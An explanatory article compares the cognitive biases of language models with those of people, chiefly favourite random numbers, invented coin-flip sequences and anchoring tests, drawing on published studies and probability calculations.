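# Why language models trained on human text share human cognitive biases, and when that helps or harms

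## What a cognitive bias is and how a language model produces an answer

People asked for a random number from 1 to 10 are most likely to say 7, and most chatbots favour 7 too. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) asked six language models in seven languages for a random number and found that 7 was the overall favourite, as it had been in an informal poll of about 9,000 American college students. Any single 7 is as good a random number as 3, so the mistake appears only over many requests, when one of the ten numbers comes up far more than a tenth of the time.

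Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from text that people wrote, and then from answers that people wrote or rated. People make systematic errors of judgement, which psychologists have studied for half a century, and researchers who give models the psychologists' tests keep finding some of the same errors. It is harder to establish whether the models got those errors from people, and when the errors matter. A model should err as people do when it stands in for them in a trial survey, but not when it picks a lottery winner.

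### Biases, heuristics and standards

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a stated standard of correctness. "Systematic" means that the errors lean one way, so they don't cancel out as more answers are collected. A heuristic is a simple rule of judgement that often works but sometimes produces a bias. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) introduced the two ideas as a pair in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, which describes three heuristics that people use to estimate probabilities and quantities. They thought these heuristics were usually effective but prone to predictable errors, and gave an example from eyesight. People judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks, which is a reasonable heuristic because distant things do look hazier. But it produces a bias in fog, where people overestimate distances, and in very clear air, where they underestimate them.

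An answer can be biased only relative to a standard, and the standard varies with the task. For the random number, it comes from probability theory, which gives each of the ten numbers a one-in-ten chance. For an argument, it comes from logic, and the test is whether the conclusion follows from the premises. People tend to accept an invalid argument when they already believe its conclusion ("belief bias"). For a choice, often nobody can say which option is right, so the standard is only consistency. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) gives the usual example of a medical treatment with a 90% survival rate, which is the same as a 10% mortality rate. A patient may accept or refuse the treatment, but one who accepts it under the first description and refuses it under the second shows a framing effect.

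The standard also has to fit the question. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, compares models with an older survey in which psychologists asked passers-by for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind. Someone who answers 7 has broken no rule, because the standard of equal chances applies only when the request says "random".

In everyday speech, "bias" mostly means social prejudice, such as a worse loan offer to applicants of one race, and this is easy to confuse with cognitive bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes cognitive bias from gender and political bias, which researchers had studied in models for longer. The categories overlap, though, because the paper's list of 30 cognitive biases includes stereotyping and favouritism towards one's own group.

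Statisticians use "bias" for any distortion that pushes a result in a constant direction. NIST's *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report from the US standards agency, contrasts this with random error, which balances out on average. A telephone poll that misses everyone without a telephone has a statistical bias even if nobody involved made an error of judgement. Cognitive bias also has a constant direction, but it does not always involve a true value that the answer misses, as in the survival and mortality example, where there are only two answers that disagree with each other.

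### From prompt to answer

A language model works on pieces of text called tokens, such as a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The two steps repeat with the longer text until the software draws a token that marks the end of the answer.

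Ansari reports the probabilities that Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, assigned to possible first tokens of an answer. The prompt asked for a random integer and nothing else. The model gave "Sure" a probability of 0.407, "Let" 0.192 and "I" 0.071, so the most likely first token was not a number, despite the instruction.

Numbers can take more than one token. If a model writes 10 as "1" followed by "0", then

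P(10) = P("1") × P("0" after "1") × P(stop after "10").

The last factor matters because the answers 1 and 10 start with the same token. Suppose a model gives "1" a probability of 0.10 as the first token, then gives stopping a probability of 0.70 and "0" a probability of 0.30. The answer 1 then has a probability of 0.07, and 10 has 0.03 if the model always stops there. Ansari directly computed the probability of every candidate number this way for 18 families of open-weight models (models whose internal numbers anyone can download), none larger than 8 billion parameters. Companies that sell closed models do not expose these probabilities in full, so a researcher has to ask for one value at a time in separate conversations, where the model cannot see its earlier answers, and count the answers. This is called independent sampling. Coronado-Blázquez collected 100 such answers for each combination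 of model, language, range and temperature setting.

A favourite number could come from the model's probabilities or from the draw that picks a token. The draw is random, so a token with probability 0.3 comes up about 30% of the time. However, many services discard the least likely tokens before drawing, which could exaggerate a favourite. Ansari measured this effect using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps between each number's probability and its fair share. For the range 1 to 10, the distance is 0 when every number has a probability of one tenth and 0.9 when the answer is always 7. For the range 1 to 30, discarding unlikely tokens added a median of 0.035 to the distance. The median distance for instruction-following models was already 0.739 without discarding, so nearly all of the unevenness comes from the probabilities.

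Temperature is the setting that makes the draw more even or more concentrated. It raises each token's probability p to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability = p^(1/T) ÷ (the sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens).

If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.67 and 0.33. At 0, the software always picks the likelier token. A high temperature makes a model less likely to give its favourite number, but it also raises the probability of unlikely tokens, including those that make no sense. At a temperature of 2, Coronado-Blázquez got gibberish after the number in roughly 10 to 15% of answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

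Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, sometimes in thousands of tokens, and sample each of those tokens the same way they sample the answer. The probability of 7 as the final answer then depends on what the working happens to contain. With its default settings, Qwen3-0.6B gives a probability of 0.99965 to the marker that opens the working. Ansari switched reasoning off to measure the answer directly, and warns that his results for the Qwen3 family may not hold with it on.

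### Where the probabilities come from

Developers train a model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of writing. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably carry out requests. To get base models to produce numbers, Ansari had to show them two examples, a request for a number from 1 to 7 with the answer 4 and a request for a number from 1 to 12 with the answer 9, and let them continue the pattern.

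Post-training covers the later stages, which teach the model to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. One part, called instruction tuning or finetuning, uses example requests with good answers, many of them written by people. Another part, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses people's ratings of the model's own answers to make the kinds of answer they preferred more probable. Public chatbots have gone through all these stages. Each stage changes the probabilities, so a chatbot's bias may come from pretraining, post-training, or both.

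### Measuring a bias with paired prompts

For random numbers, researchers can compare the answers with the correct probabilities. Most judgements, however, have no known correct answer. For example, nobody knows what share of its testing equipment a semiconductor company should give to a new testing protocol. Researchers can still test for bias by asking the question twice and changing something that shouldn't affect the answer.

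Malberg and colleagues built a benchmark of 30,000 such pairs, covering 30 biases in 200 management scenarios with five versions of each combination, and ran it on 20 models from 2024 or earlier. One item, which Itzhak and colleagues reproduce, tests for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen even when it is irrelevant. The prompt gives the model the role of a quality assurance manager who must allocate testing equipment. The control version contains the question "Which allocation level do you choose for this purpose?" and eleven options from 0% to 100%. The treatment version is identical except for a question placed before that one, "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?", in which the 74 is arbitrary. The model answers the two versions separately.

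In its commonest form the benchmark's score is

score = k × (control answer − treatment answer) ÷ (the larger of the two answers).

Here k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction that people show. Scores run from −1 to 1. If a model picks 50% in the control version and 70% after the question about 74%, the difference of 20 is divided by the larger answer, 70, to give a score of 0.29. A score of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and a negative score means the answer moved the other way. The 20 models averaged 0.39 on anchoring, ranging from −0.05 to 0.67.

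The size of a score depends heavily on what the shift is divided by. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) reused 30 of the benchmark's items on newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, but divided the shift by the length of the answer scale. Moves from 50% to 70% and from 10% to 30% then both score 0.20, whereas the benchmark's formula gives the second move 0.67. *CogBias* (2026) reports the results of its judgement tests as a plain shift in percentage points, which would be 20 in both cases. The signs of scores can therefore be compared across studies much more reliably than their sizes.

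A single pair shows very little. As a check, Malberg and colleagues also scored a program that picked options at random, and its scores averaged about 0, as expected. When they ignored the signs and averaged only the sizes, the random program averaged 0.54 and the real models 0.36. Random answers differ a lot within a pair, and those differences cancel out only when the signs are kept. Ranking models by the size of their bias therefore partly ranks them by how scattered their answers are. A low average can also be misleading. The smallest Llama model had one, but it failed to choose any option in a third of the tests.

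Malberg and colleagues and *CogBias* set the temperature to 0, which makes the answers nearly repeatable but can miss an anchor that shifts the probabilities without changing the most likely answer. Kraishan drew ten answers to each version at a temperature of 1 and compared the means, which catches smaller shifts but requires more calls.

The weakest point of the method is probably the claim that the changed detail is irrelevant. In a real office, a colleague who asks whether you mean to allocate more than 74% may well have a reason for naming that figure, and adjusting towards it could be sensible. Kraishan uses "bias" only to mean sensitivity to the manipulation, without judging whether either answer is good. The score is a sound measure of that sensitivity, but calling the sensitivity an error also requires accepting that the detail should not affect the answer.

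### The argument from imitation

The reasoning that leads people to expect human errors in language models is short. Malberg and colleagues get through it in three sentences. Spelled out, it runs:

1. People err systematically in judgement and choice.
2. The text they write and the ratings they give carry those errors.
3. Training makes a model reproduce the regularities in that text and those ratings.
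4. So the model errs as people do.

An inherited bias is one that a model acquired by learning from material people produced. Malberg and colleagues say only that models likely inherit human biases. Coronado-Blázquez goes much further and writes that models are "nothing but reproducing our own human cognitive biases". His evidence is that models give numbers similar to those people give. Inheritance would produce this resemblance, but the models could have come to favour the same numbers in some other way, and he did not examine any training data.

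The conclusion also predicts that models err in the same direction as humans, not just that they have biases. A model that reliably scores −0.4 on some test is biased, but in the opposite direction from humans, so it counts against the argument for that bias.

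## Invented coin flips: people and models compared

Coin flips are a good test of whether models err in the same direction as people, because probability theory describes how a fair coin behaves and psychologists have been asking people to imitate one since at least the 1950s.

### What a fair coin produces

A coin is fair if heads and tails each have a probability of one half. Its flips are independent if the earlier results don't change the probability of the next one. Under those conditions, every sequence of eight flips has the same probability, 1 in 256, so HHHHHHHH is as likely as HTTHTHHT.

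A switch is a flip that differs from the one before it. Eight flips contain seven chances to switch, each with a probability of one half, so they average 3.5 switches. Twenty flips average 9.5.

Long runs of the same side are more common than most people expect. To work out how common, label each of the last 19 flips in a sequence of 20 "same" or "switch", depending on the flip before it. A run of four needs three "same" labels in a row. There are 2^19 = 524,288 equally likely ways to fill in the labels. The number of ways that avoid three "same" labels in a row is 2 for one label, 4 for two and 7 for three, and after that each count is the sum of the previous three. For 19 labels it comes to 121,415, so

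P(a run of four or more) = 1 − 121,415 ÷ 524,288 ≈ 0.77.

The same calculation with four "same" labels gives a probability of about 0.46 for a run of five or more. An equal number of heads and tails is also rarer than it sounds. Eight flips give exactly four heads 27% of the time, and twenty flips give exactly ten heads 18% of the time.

Van Koevering and Kleinberg, in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, print the sequence HTHHTTHTTHHTTTHHTHHT, which GPT-4 produced at a temperature of 1.5. It has ten heads, eleven switches and no run longer than three. A fair coin could easily have produced it, since about 23% of fair 20-flip sequences have no run of four or more. As with a favourite number, the bias appears only over many answers.

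### The people and the models

Van Koevering and Kleinberg tested six models from 2023 and 2024: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters each), Google's Gemma 2 (27 billion) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). They asked for a single flip with "Flip a coin." and "Flip a fair coin.", and for a sequence with "Flip 20 coins." and "Flip 20 fair coins." They made each request in a separate conversation and used twelve temperatures from 0 to 1.5. Above 1.5, the answers contained so much random text that the researchers could not find the flips.

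At every temperature, some answers contained no usable sequence. Until the researchers added the word "simulate" to the prompt, Gemma's answers were statements that it could not flip coins. The researchers discarded any answer with fewer than ten readable flips and tried again, up to three times. This matters most for GPT-3.5, because 78% of its answers at a temperature of 1 were unusable, so its results describe only the minority that remained. In the list of models, the identifier given for Llama 3.1 is that of a Llama 3 model, so I wouldn't put much weight on differences between those two in the main experiment.

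The two benchmarks for people disagree. *Making Sense of Randomness* (Falk and Konold, 1997) tabulated studies in which people invented random sequences and found average switching rates between 56% and 63%. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan, 2017) reports a much larger set of sequences, collected through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Most participants wrote 50 strings of eight flips, with 30 seconds for each, and the instructions promised payment only if a program could not confidently identify the strings as human. Excluding people who had repeated any string more than five times left 21,975 strings from 471 people, who switched on only 52.68% of flips.

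The promise of payment may explain part of the gap, since Falk and Konold mention several studies in which more motivating instructions produced more random sequences. Van Koevering and Kleinberg use both benchmarks. They quote about 60% for switching and plot the 2017 data for the balance of heads and tails. Whether a model shows amplification, meaning a stronger form of a human bias than people have, can depend on the benchmark.

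### The first flip

People's invented sequences are biased from the first flip. Bar-Hillel, Peer and Acquisti (2014), in *Heads or Tails?*, reanalysed several older data sets and found that about 80% of people start with heads. In Van Koevering and Kleinberg's pooled data, over 94% of the models' sequences started with heads.

Pooling doesn't seem to have inflated that figure, even though a low temperature turns a mild preference into a near certainty. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, the six models still average 94% on the prompt "Flip 20 fair coins", ranging from 81% for Llama 3.1 to 100% for GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma. Results for single flips are similar. Qwen gave heads 81% of the time at that temperature, almost exactly the human figure, and Llama 3 gave no tails in 660 flips at temperatures from 0 to 1.

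The resemblance weakens when the wording changes. Bar-Hillel and her colleagues first attributed people's preference for heads to the common phrase "heads or tails", but found in experiments that small changes, such as naming tails first in the instructions, could reverse it. They concluded that people favour whichever of two options they meet first. Van Koevering and Kleinberg cite figures from this research of 87% heads when the instructions name heads first and 67% when they name tails first.

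Among the models, only GPT-3.5 moved clearly in that direction, from 76% to 50%. Naming tails first made heads more common for Qwen (from 47% to 91%), Llama 3 (from 50% to 80%) and Gemma (from 79% to 94%), while GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 barely changed. The researchers ran this test at a temperature of 1.5, where many answers were unusable, so the smaller shifts may be noise. The shifts for Qwen and Llama 3 are harder to dismiss as noise, and they go in the opposite direction. These models prefer heads, as people do, but they don't share the sensitivity to order that seems to produce that preference in people. Van Koevering and Kleinberg suspect that the models' preference comes more from the fixed order of the phrase "heads or tails" in written English.

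Newer models still produce skewed coin flips. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several models, when asked for single coin tosses in English and Chinese, came close to an even split in one language but almost always chose the same side in the other. Kimi-K2.5 and Doubao Seed 1.6, two Chinese models, strongly favored one side without always choosing it. The change from a near-even split to a near-constant answer is hard to explain as a copy of a stable human habit, though a person's preference might also vary between languages.

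### Switching, runs and balance

After the first flip, the main human error is over-alternation, or switching between heads and tails more often than a fair coin would. A fair coin averages 3.5 switches in eight flips. A switching rate of 60% gives 4.2, and the rate in the 2017 data gives 3.7. Most of the models in Van Koevering and Kleinberg's main experiment averaged around 5, even at the higher temperatures. At a temperature of 0, GPT-4 often alternated through the whole sequence (HTHTHT...).

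In a follow-up at a temperature of 1, the researchers asked the models for only letters separated by spaces. GPT-4 then switched on 68% of flips, and the smaller 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 on 65%. These rates are still above the human averages, but the Llama rate is only just outside the range in Falk and Konold's table. Models therefore exaggerate over-alternation on average, though how much depends a lot on the set-up.

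A modest increase in the switching rate makes long runs much less common. If each flip has a 50% chance of differing from the one before, a sequence of 20 flips contains a run of five or more 46% of the time. At a switching rate of 60%, this falls to 24%, and at about 71%, it falls to 8%. People write too few long runs, and the models mostly write even fewer. With a fair coin, one in eight stretches of three flips should be all heads, but the models' sequences contained almost none.

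*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) found the same shortage in text-davinci-003, an earlier version of GPT-3.5. A simple model based on the average of the last five flips reproduced part of the pattern. The still older text-davinci-002 produced heavily lopsided sequences whose mix of heads and tails did not follow the requested probability, so language models do not automatically write human-looking coin flips.

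GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception in Van Koevering and Kleinberg's data. It sometimes wrote runs of five or more, and at low temperatures it favoured tails, which is not a typical human error. They compare its irregularity to the noise in human sequences, but that may be too generous, given how many of its answers they had to discard.

People also write too many strings with about half heads and too few with a lopsided count. The models' strings mostly cluster even more tightly around four heads in eight. Over-alternation produces much of this excess balance and most of the shortage of long runs, because a string that alternates perfectly has exactly four heads in every eight flips, and a run of four requires three flips in a row without a switch. A model that matches people on all three measures therefore provides closer to one piece of evidence than three.

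A more demanding comparison is how people and models continue a particular sequence of flips. Kleinberg and colleagues calculated how often people wrote heads after each pattern of three flips, and compared their figures with those from an older experiment by Rapoport and Budescu. Van Koevering and Kleinberg estimated the models' probabilities of heads after the same patterns, using a prompt that already contained the earlier flips.

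| Last three flips | Fair coin | People (Kleinberg and colleagues) | People (Rapoport and Budescu) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| TTT | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| HTH | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| THT | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

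In every row, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are on the same side of one half as people, with GPT-4 more extreme. The other three models don't match people in every row. After three heads, both Llama models make a fourth more likely than tails, and after four heads they raise the probability of a fifth to 0.74, which is the opposite of what people do. These models over-alternate when they write whole sequences, but when they switch differs in detail from when people do.

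Other quirks have no known human counterpart. Llama 3 began 638 of 655 sequences with HTHH, including every one at temperatures up to 0.6. When the researchers asked for the flips as a string without spaces, the switching rate of Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter version dropped from 65% to 38%, from too often to too rarely. GPT-4 also switched less in that format, but its rate stayed above 50%.

With spaces kept, six models still switched too often across eight versions of the task, including random walks, die rolls and the assignment of patients to a treatment or control group. Switching rates were highest in the patient version, at up to 80% for Llama 3.1. Because the bias appeared across subjects, it is unlikely that the models have only learned something about coins. The researchers also found hardly any written-out coin flips when they searched training text.

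### Predicting the next flip

The measures so far each look for a particular kind of pattern. A broader approach is to let a program look for any pattern it can use to predict the next flip. The program gives a probability p of heads, and its error is

error = (result − p)²,

where the result is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Always answering 0.5 gives an error of 0.25, and nobody can do better against a fair coin in the long run. If a source switches 60% of the time and has no other pattern, the best possible error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

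Kleinberg and colleagues had enough strings to calculate how often people chose heads after each possible sequence of seven flips. Predicting from those frequencies gave an error of 0.243. Two established theories of how people misjudge randomness, adapted to the task, had an error of 0.249, and the switching rate alone would give about the same. Most of what is predictable about these people's flips must therefore lie in longer patterns, and the theories captured only about 15% of it.

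Van Koevering and Kleinberg predicted each model's eighth flip from the previous seven, using a regression that also accounted for runs and switches. The errors were mostly well below 0.25 at low temperatures and seldom reached it at high ones. The low-temperature results deserve little weight, since a model that repeats almost the same sequence every time is predictable whatever that sequence is. But at higher temperatures, too, the models were mostly easier to predict than people.

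The models' results varied widely. The paper's figures are 0.149 for Llama 3 and 0.248 for Llama 3.1, and the second is closer to chance than the figure for people. The two versions differ this much even though, as far as anyone has reported, makers of language models did not set out to fix coin flips.

### Why people switch too often

Kahneman and Tversky gave the best-known explanation in 1972. They argued that people judge a sequence by how well it represents the process behind it, and expect even a short stretch to look typical of a fair coin, with about equal numbers of heads and tails in no obvious order. Someone who invents flips to meet that expectation will break up runs too early. The same expectation leads to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that chance will soon correct itself, so that tails is due after several heads.

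Falk and Konold found this convincing as a description but weak as a theory. It doesn't specify how short a stretch must look balanced, so it can't predict whether people will switch 55% or 75% of the time. They proposed that people call a sequence random when they can't find a short way to encode it. In a small experiment, ten people memorised sequences that a different group had already rated for randomness. Memorisation time correlated at 0.89 with rated randomness, while a standard mathematical measure of the sequences' disorder correlated at only 0.54 with the same ratings.

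Another explanation, from Kareev, is that people try to write a typical sequence, with equal numbers of heads and tails, but can only keep the last few flips in mind. Balancing the count over a few flips requires a lot of switching. Other psychologists argued instead that people would do better if they could forget their earlier choices. Falk and Konold point out that both could be true. Someone with no memory would start afresh at each flip, which is what independence means, and someone with unlimited memory could take the whole sequence into account, but people's memory is somewhere in between.

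Memory can't fully explain the mistake, though, because people also make it when they can see the entire sequence. Falk had 219 people rate sequences of 21 symbols, and they gave the highest ratings to sequences that switched symbols 60% of the time, the same rate as in sequences people make up themselves.

The memory explanation also fits models poorly. In *Who "Believes" in the Gambler's Fallacy and Why?*, a study of how people generate and judge coin flips, each letter a participant typed replaced the last one on the screen, so participants had to rely on memory for earlier flips. A language model has all the earlier flips in its answer as input when it generates the next one. If short memory causes the human error, models must make a similar error for another reason, perhaps because they learned from text that reflects the human one.

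Hahn and Warren suggested in 2009 that the supposed error is partly a fair reading of experience. In *A Re-Examination of "Bias" in Human Randomness Perception*, Warren, Gostoli and colleagues (2017) explain that people's expectations may reflect real features of random sequences, as someone with limited memory and attention encounters them. A calculation with 20 fair flips shows how this could work. HHHH and HHHT each appear 17/16 times on average, but HHHH is missing from more sequences because its appearances cluster, with five heads in a row containing it twice. HHHT appears at least once in 75% of sequences, and HHHH in only 48%. A person who remembers whether a pattern appeared, but not how often, would reasonably come to regard HHHH as rarer.

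That would make the belief less foolish, but the sequences people write would still be wrong for a fair coin. It would also mean that models could learn a similar expectation from patterns in data, without copying anyone's mistaken beliefs about coins.

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that models understand probabilities but struggle to sample from them. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) describes earlier coin-flip research on models including Llama 3.1, GPT-4.1-nano and DeepSeek-V3 as showing a similar gap between knowledge and sampling. Falk and Konold had already warned of a similar gap in people, comparing it to recognising a scene that one can't draw. This was one reason they preferred to study how people judge sequences rather than the sequences people invent.

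### Whether competition makes people more random

All the human figures above come from people who were asked to look random. People seem to do better when randomness helps them win. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Opponents can exploit a player's habits. Rapoport and Budescu found in 1992 that people playing this game produced more random sequences than people explicitly told to be random. Yuan and Tessler (2017) started from this result in building their own models of the game. Budescu and Rapoport later argued that the game helps by interfering with players' memory of their earlier choices.

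Wong, Merholz and Maoz (2021), in *Characterizing human random-sequence generation in competitive and non-competitive environments using Lempel–Ziv complexity*, tested how far the improvement goes. Students first tried to choose rock, paper or scissors at random 200 times. They then played 200 rounds against a computer that searched their earlier choices for patterns, and finally repeated the first task. The researchers scored each sequence by how much a compression program could shorten it, since repetitive sequences compress better than random ones. They compared the scores with those of sequences from a random number generator.

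During the game, the students' sequences were statistically indistinguishable from the computer's. This doesn't prove they were perfectly random, because another measure or a larger group might have shown a difference. Students who knew that the computer was looking for patterns, and that they had to be random to win, did no better than students who knew nothing about its strategy. The improvement disappeared when the game ended and the students went back to producing random choices on request.

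## Picking a random number: the favourites of people and of models

It is easier to tell whether two sets of preferences match when people and models choose from ten or a hundred numbers than when they choose heads or tails. They can only favour one side of a coin, but with more options they can avoid some numbers and favour the rest to different degrees.

### The numbers people pick

*The predominance of seven and the apparent spontaneity of numerical choices* (Psotka and Kubovy, 1976) reports the survey of passers-by mentioned earlier, which asked for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind. Popular accounts often say that about 28% of people pick 7 when asked for a random number. That figure goes back to this survey, although it did not ask for a random number. Ansari traces the exact figure, 28.4%, to a pool of 1,770 people, the 558 in this survey and those in three earlier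 ones.

Other groups also favour 7. The science news site IFLScience cites a 1972 study in which 533 schoolchildren wrote down a number between 0 and 9. They chose 7 by far the most often, and the site mentions similar results from Kenya and Australia. *A short note on number preference* describes two competing explanations, one cultural and one cognitive.

The cultural explanation is that people pick 7 because of its special associations, such as the days of the week. Leslie, who writes the newsletter *The Ruffian*, describes follow-up experiments that count against this. When Psotka and Kubovy asked for a number from 6 to 15, only 17% chose 7, although its associations hadn't changed. The share was also about 17% when the researcher casually added "like 7" to the usual question. When the range was 20 to 29, 27.7% of 166 people chose 27, but when it was 70 to 79, only 15.5% of 139 chose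 77.

Psotka and Kubovy concluded that people choose a number that will look spontaneous. They conjectured that people arrive at 7 by elimination: 0 and 1 are at the end of the range, 5 is the traditional middle, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are even, and 3, 6 and 9 are multiples of three. The same rules leave 7, 11 and 13 in the range from 6 to 15, which may be why people choose 7 less often there. In the range from 70 to 79, 77 is too obvious. 7 itself also becomes too obvious once the researcher has mentioned it.

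There is less evidence on how people pick from 1 to 100. In *The Consistency of Random Numbers*, Nelson (2013) surveyed nearly 570 people, asking one group for a random number and another for a favourite. The random numbers averaged 46.9 and the favourites 30.7. The most common random choices were 5, 67 and 69, which tied. Coronado-Blázquez cites a YouTube channel's much larger survey of 200,000 people. Popular choices included 7, 37, 73 and 77, and multiples of 10 were the least popular.

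People seem to avoid round numbers, but the evidence that they avoid repeated digits is weaker. The number 77 was popular in the YouTube survey, and even the 15.5% who chose it in 1976 exceeded the 10% expected by chance.

### The numbers models pick

In 2024 the data company Gramener published *LLMs have favorites numbers*, a test of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro on the range 0 to 100. Their favourites were 47, 42 and 72 respectively. All three often chose numbers ending in 7 and rarely chose single-digit numbers, multiples of 5 or repeated digits. Gramener attributed much of this to human habits. For single-digit numbers that looks wrong, since 5 and 7 were among people's most popular choices in the two surveys above. In October 2023, another company's test had found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's favourite was 42. Unless the wording of the two tests explains the difference, the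 model's favourite changed within about six months, much faster than human habits are likely to change.

Coronado-Blázquez sent six models a total of 75,600 requests for a random number. When the range was 1 to 5, the models usually chose 3 or 4. For 1 to 10, GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 (a Microsoft model) and Gemini 2.0 chose 7 about 80% of the time. For 1 to 100, the favourites were 37, 47 and 73, and most models leaned towards the upper half of the range. He believes that people also lean towards the upper half, but Nelson's average was slightly below the middle.

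The models' answers depended heavily on the language of the prompt. At a temperature of 2, Gemini 2.0 chose 7 every time in English, 54% of the time in Spanish and 34% of the time in Japanese. Llama 3.1 preferred 8 in Chinese and Russian, and DeepSeek-R1 preferred 5 in Chinese. Coronado-Blázquez attributes these differences to the models' training text in each language. This is plausible, but he did not compare the answers with surveys of people who speak those languages.

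Ansari measured exact probabilities for 33 combinations of instruction-following model and prompt format, and found agreement on short ranges but little on long ones. Thirty combinations gave 3 the highest probability in the range 1 to 5, and 28 gave 7 the highest probability in the range 1 to 10. From 1 to 100, the most common top answer was 42, known from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, while 73 came first in only six combinations.

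The models agree more on which numbers to avoid. They almost never gave the first or last number of a range, and multiples of 10 inside it typically got at most 12% of the probability they would get if every number were equally likely. Base models avoided these numbers much less. From 1 to 100, odd numbers got about twice the probability of even ones. But the models did not avoid the midpoint, which people should avoid if Psotka and Kubovy's account is right.

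*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that one model chose 7 in 97% of 200 requests for a number from 1 to 10, and 42 in 78% of requests for one from 1 to 100. When the researchers told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of its answers, so the instruction mostly replaced one favourite with another. Models from five other families preferred 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. The preference for 1 is unexpected in a model that imitates people, because people are thought to avoid the ends of a range.

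The 28% comes from many people who each answered once, and the 97% from one model that answered 200 times, so the difference between them may not be amplification. A person who likes 7 might also say it every time if they could forget having been asked. Counting each model's first choice once is closer to the human survey, and in Ansari's data 7 was the first choice of 28 out of 33 models, or 85%. This still looks like amplification, although many of those models are closely related, so they provide fewer than 33 separate answers.

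Closely related models can also have different favourites. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, studied the prompt "Give me a number between 1 and 30" in three models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Qwen3-4B gave 17 a probability of 0.79, while the larger Qwen3-8B split its probability between 15 (0.53) and 17 (0.47). They also looked for individual neurons, the small units inside a model, that affect the choice. When the range was 1 to 40, switching off one neuron in Qwen3-4B raised the share of 17s from 2% to 77%, even with wordings they had not used in the search. A favourite can therefore depend heavily on one small part of a model. Huang and Liu leave open how training produced it.

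### Why avoiding repeats is not better randomness

Psychologists also ask people for long sequences of random digits. Harrison (2024), in *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance*, gave GPT-3.5 a version of this task and collected 10,000 sequences. She compared them with an older study of 37 people by counting how often a digit followed itself and how often the next digit was one higher or one lower.

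| Pair of digits | Chance | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same digit again | 10% | 7.6% | 0.1% |
| One higher | 9% | 15.4% | 6.3% |
| One lower | 9% | 16.9% | 7.8% |

In a random sequence of digits, each has a one-in-ten chance of matching the one before, so 300 digits should contain about 30 repeats. People produce about 23, and GPT-3.5 would produce fewer than one. Harrison is therefore right that the model avoided repetitive patterns more effectively than people, but avoiding repeats makes a sequence less random. People's repeat rate is 2.4 percentage points too low, and the model's is 9.9 points too low. The model amplifies the human error, which makes it easier to predict, because anyone who has seen the last digit can almost rule it out as the next one.

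The other two rows don't fit the pattern. People step to a neighbouring digit too often, perhaps because they slip into counting. GPT-3.5 does so slightly too rarely, and is closer to chance than people are.

### One number at a time, or a list

GPT-3.5 also used all ten digits almost equally in Harrison's sequences, from 9.9% for 9 to 10.3% for 2. The sequences showed almost none of the strong favourites that appear when a model gives one number per conversation.

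*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* compares the two ways of asking across 11 models and 15 probability distributions, from a coin with a 70% chance of heads to bell curves. For each distribution, the researchers requested 1,000 values in a single reply and another 1,000 in separate conversations. They tested whether each set could plausibly have come from the right distribution. In a single reply, GPT-4o passed 6 of the 15 tests, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro passed two each, and the median model passed one. In separate conversations, ten of the 11 models passed none, and Llama 4 Scout passed only the 70% coin test.

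A list of numbers written in one conversation looks more random than answers from separate conversations because the model has its earlier numbers as input. Once it has written 7, it can give another 7 a low probability, so the counts even out. In separate conversations, every answer starts from the same text, so the probabilities are the same each time. If 7 has a probability of 0.9, about 900 of 1,000 answers will be 7, and later conversations can't correct for earlier ones.

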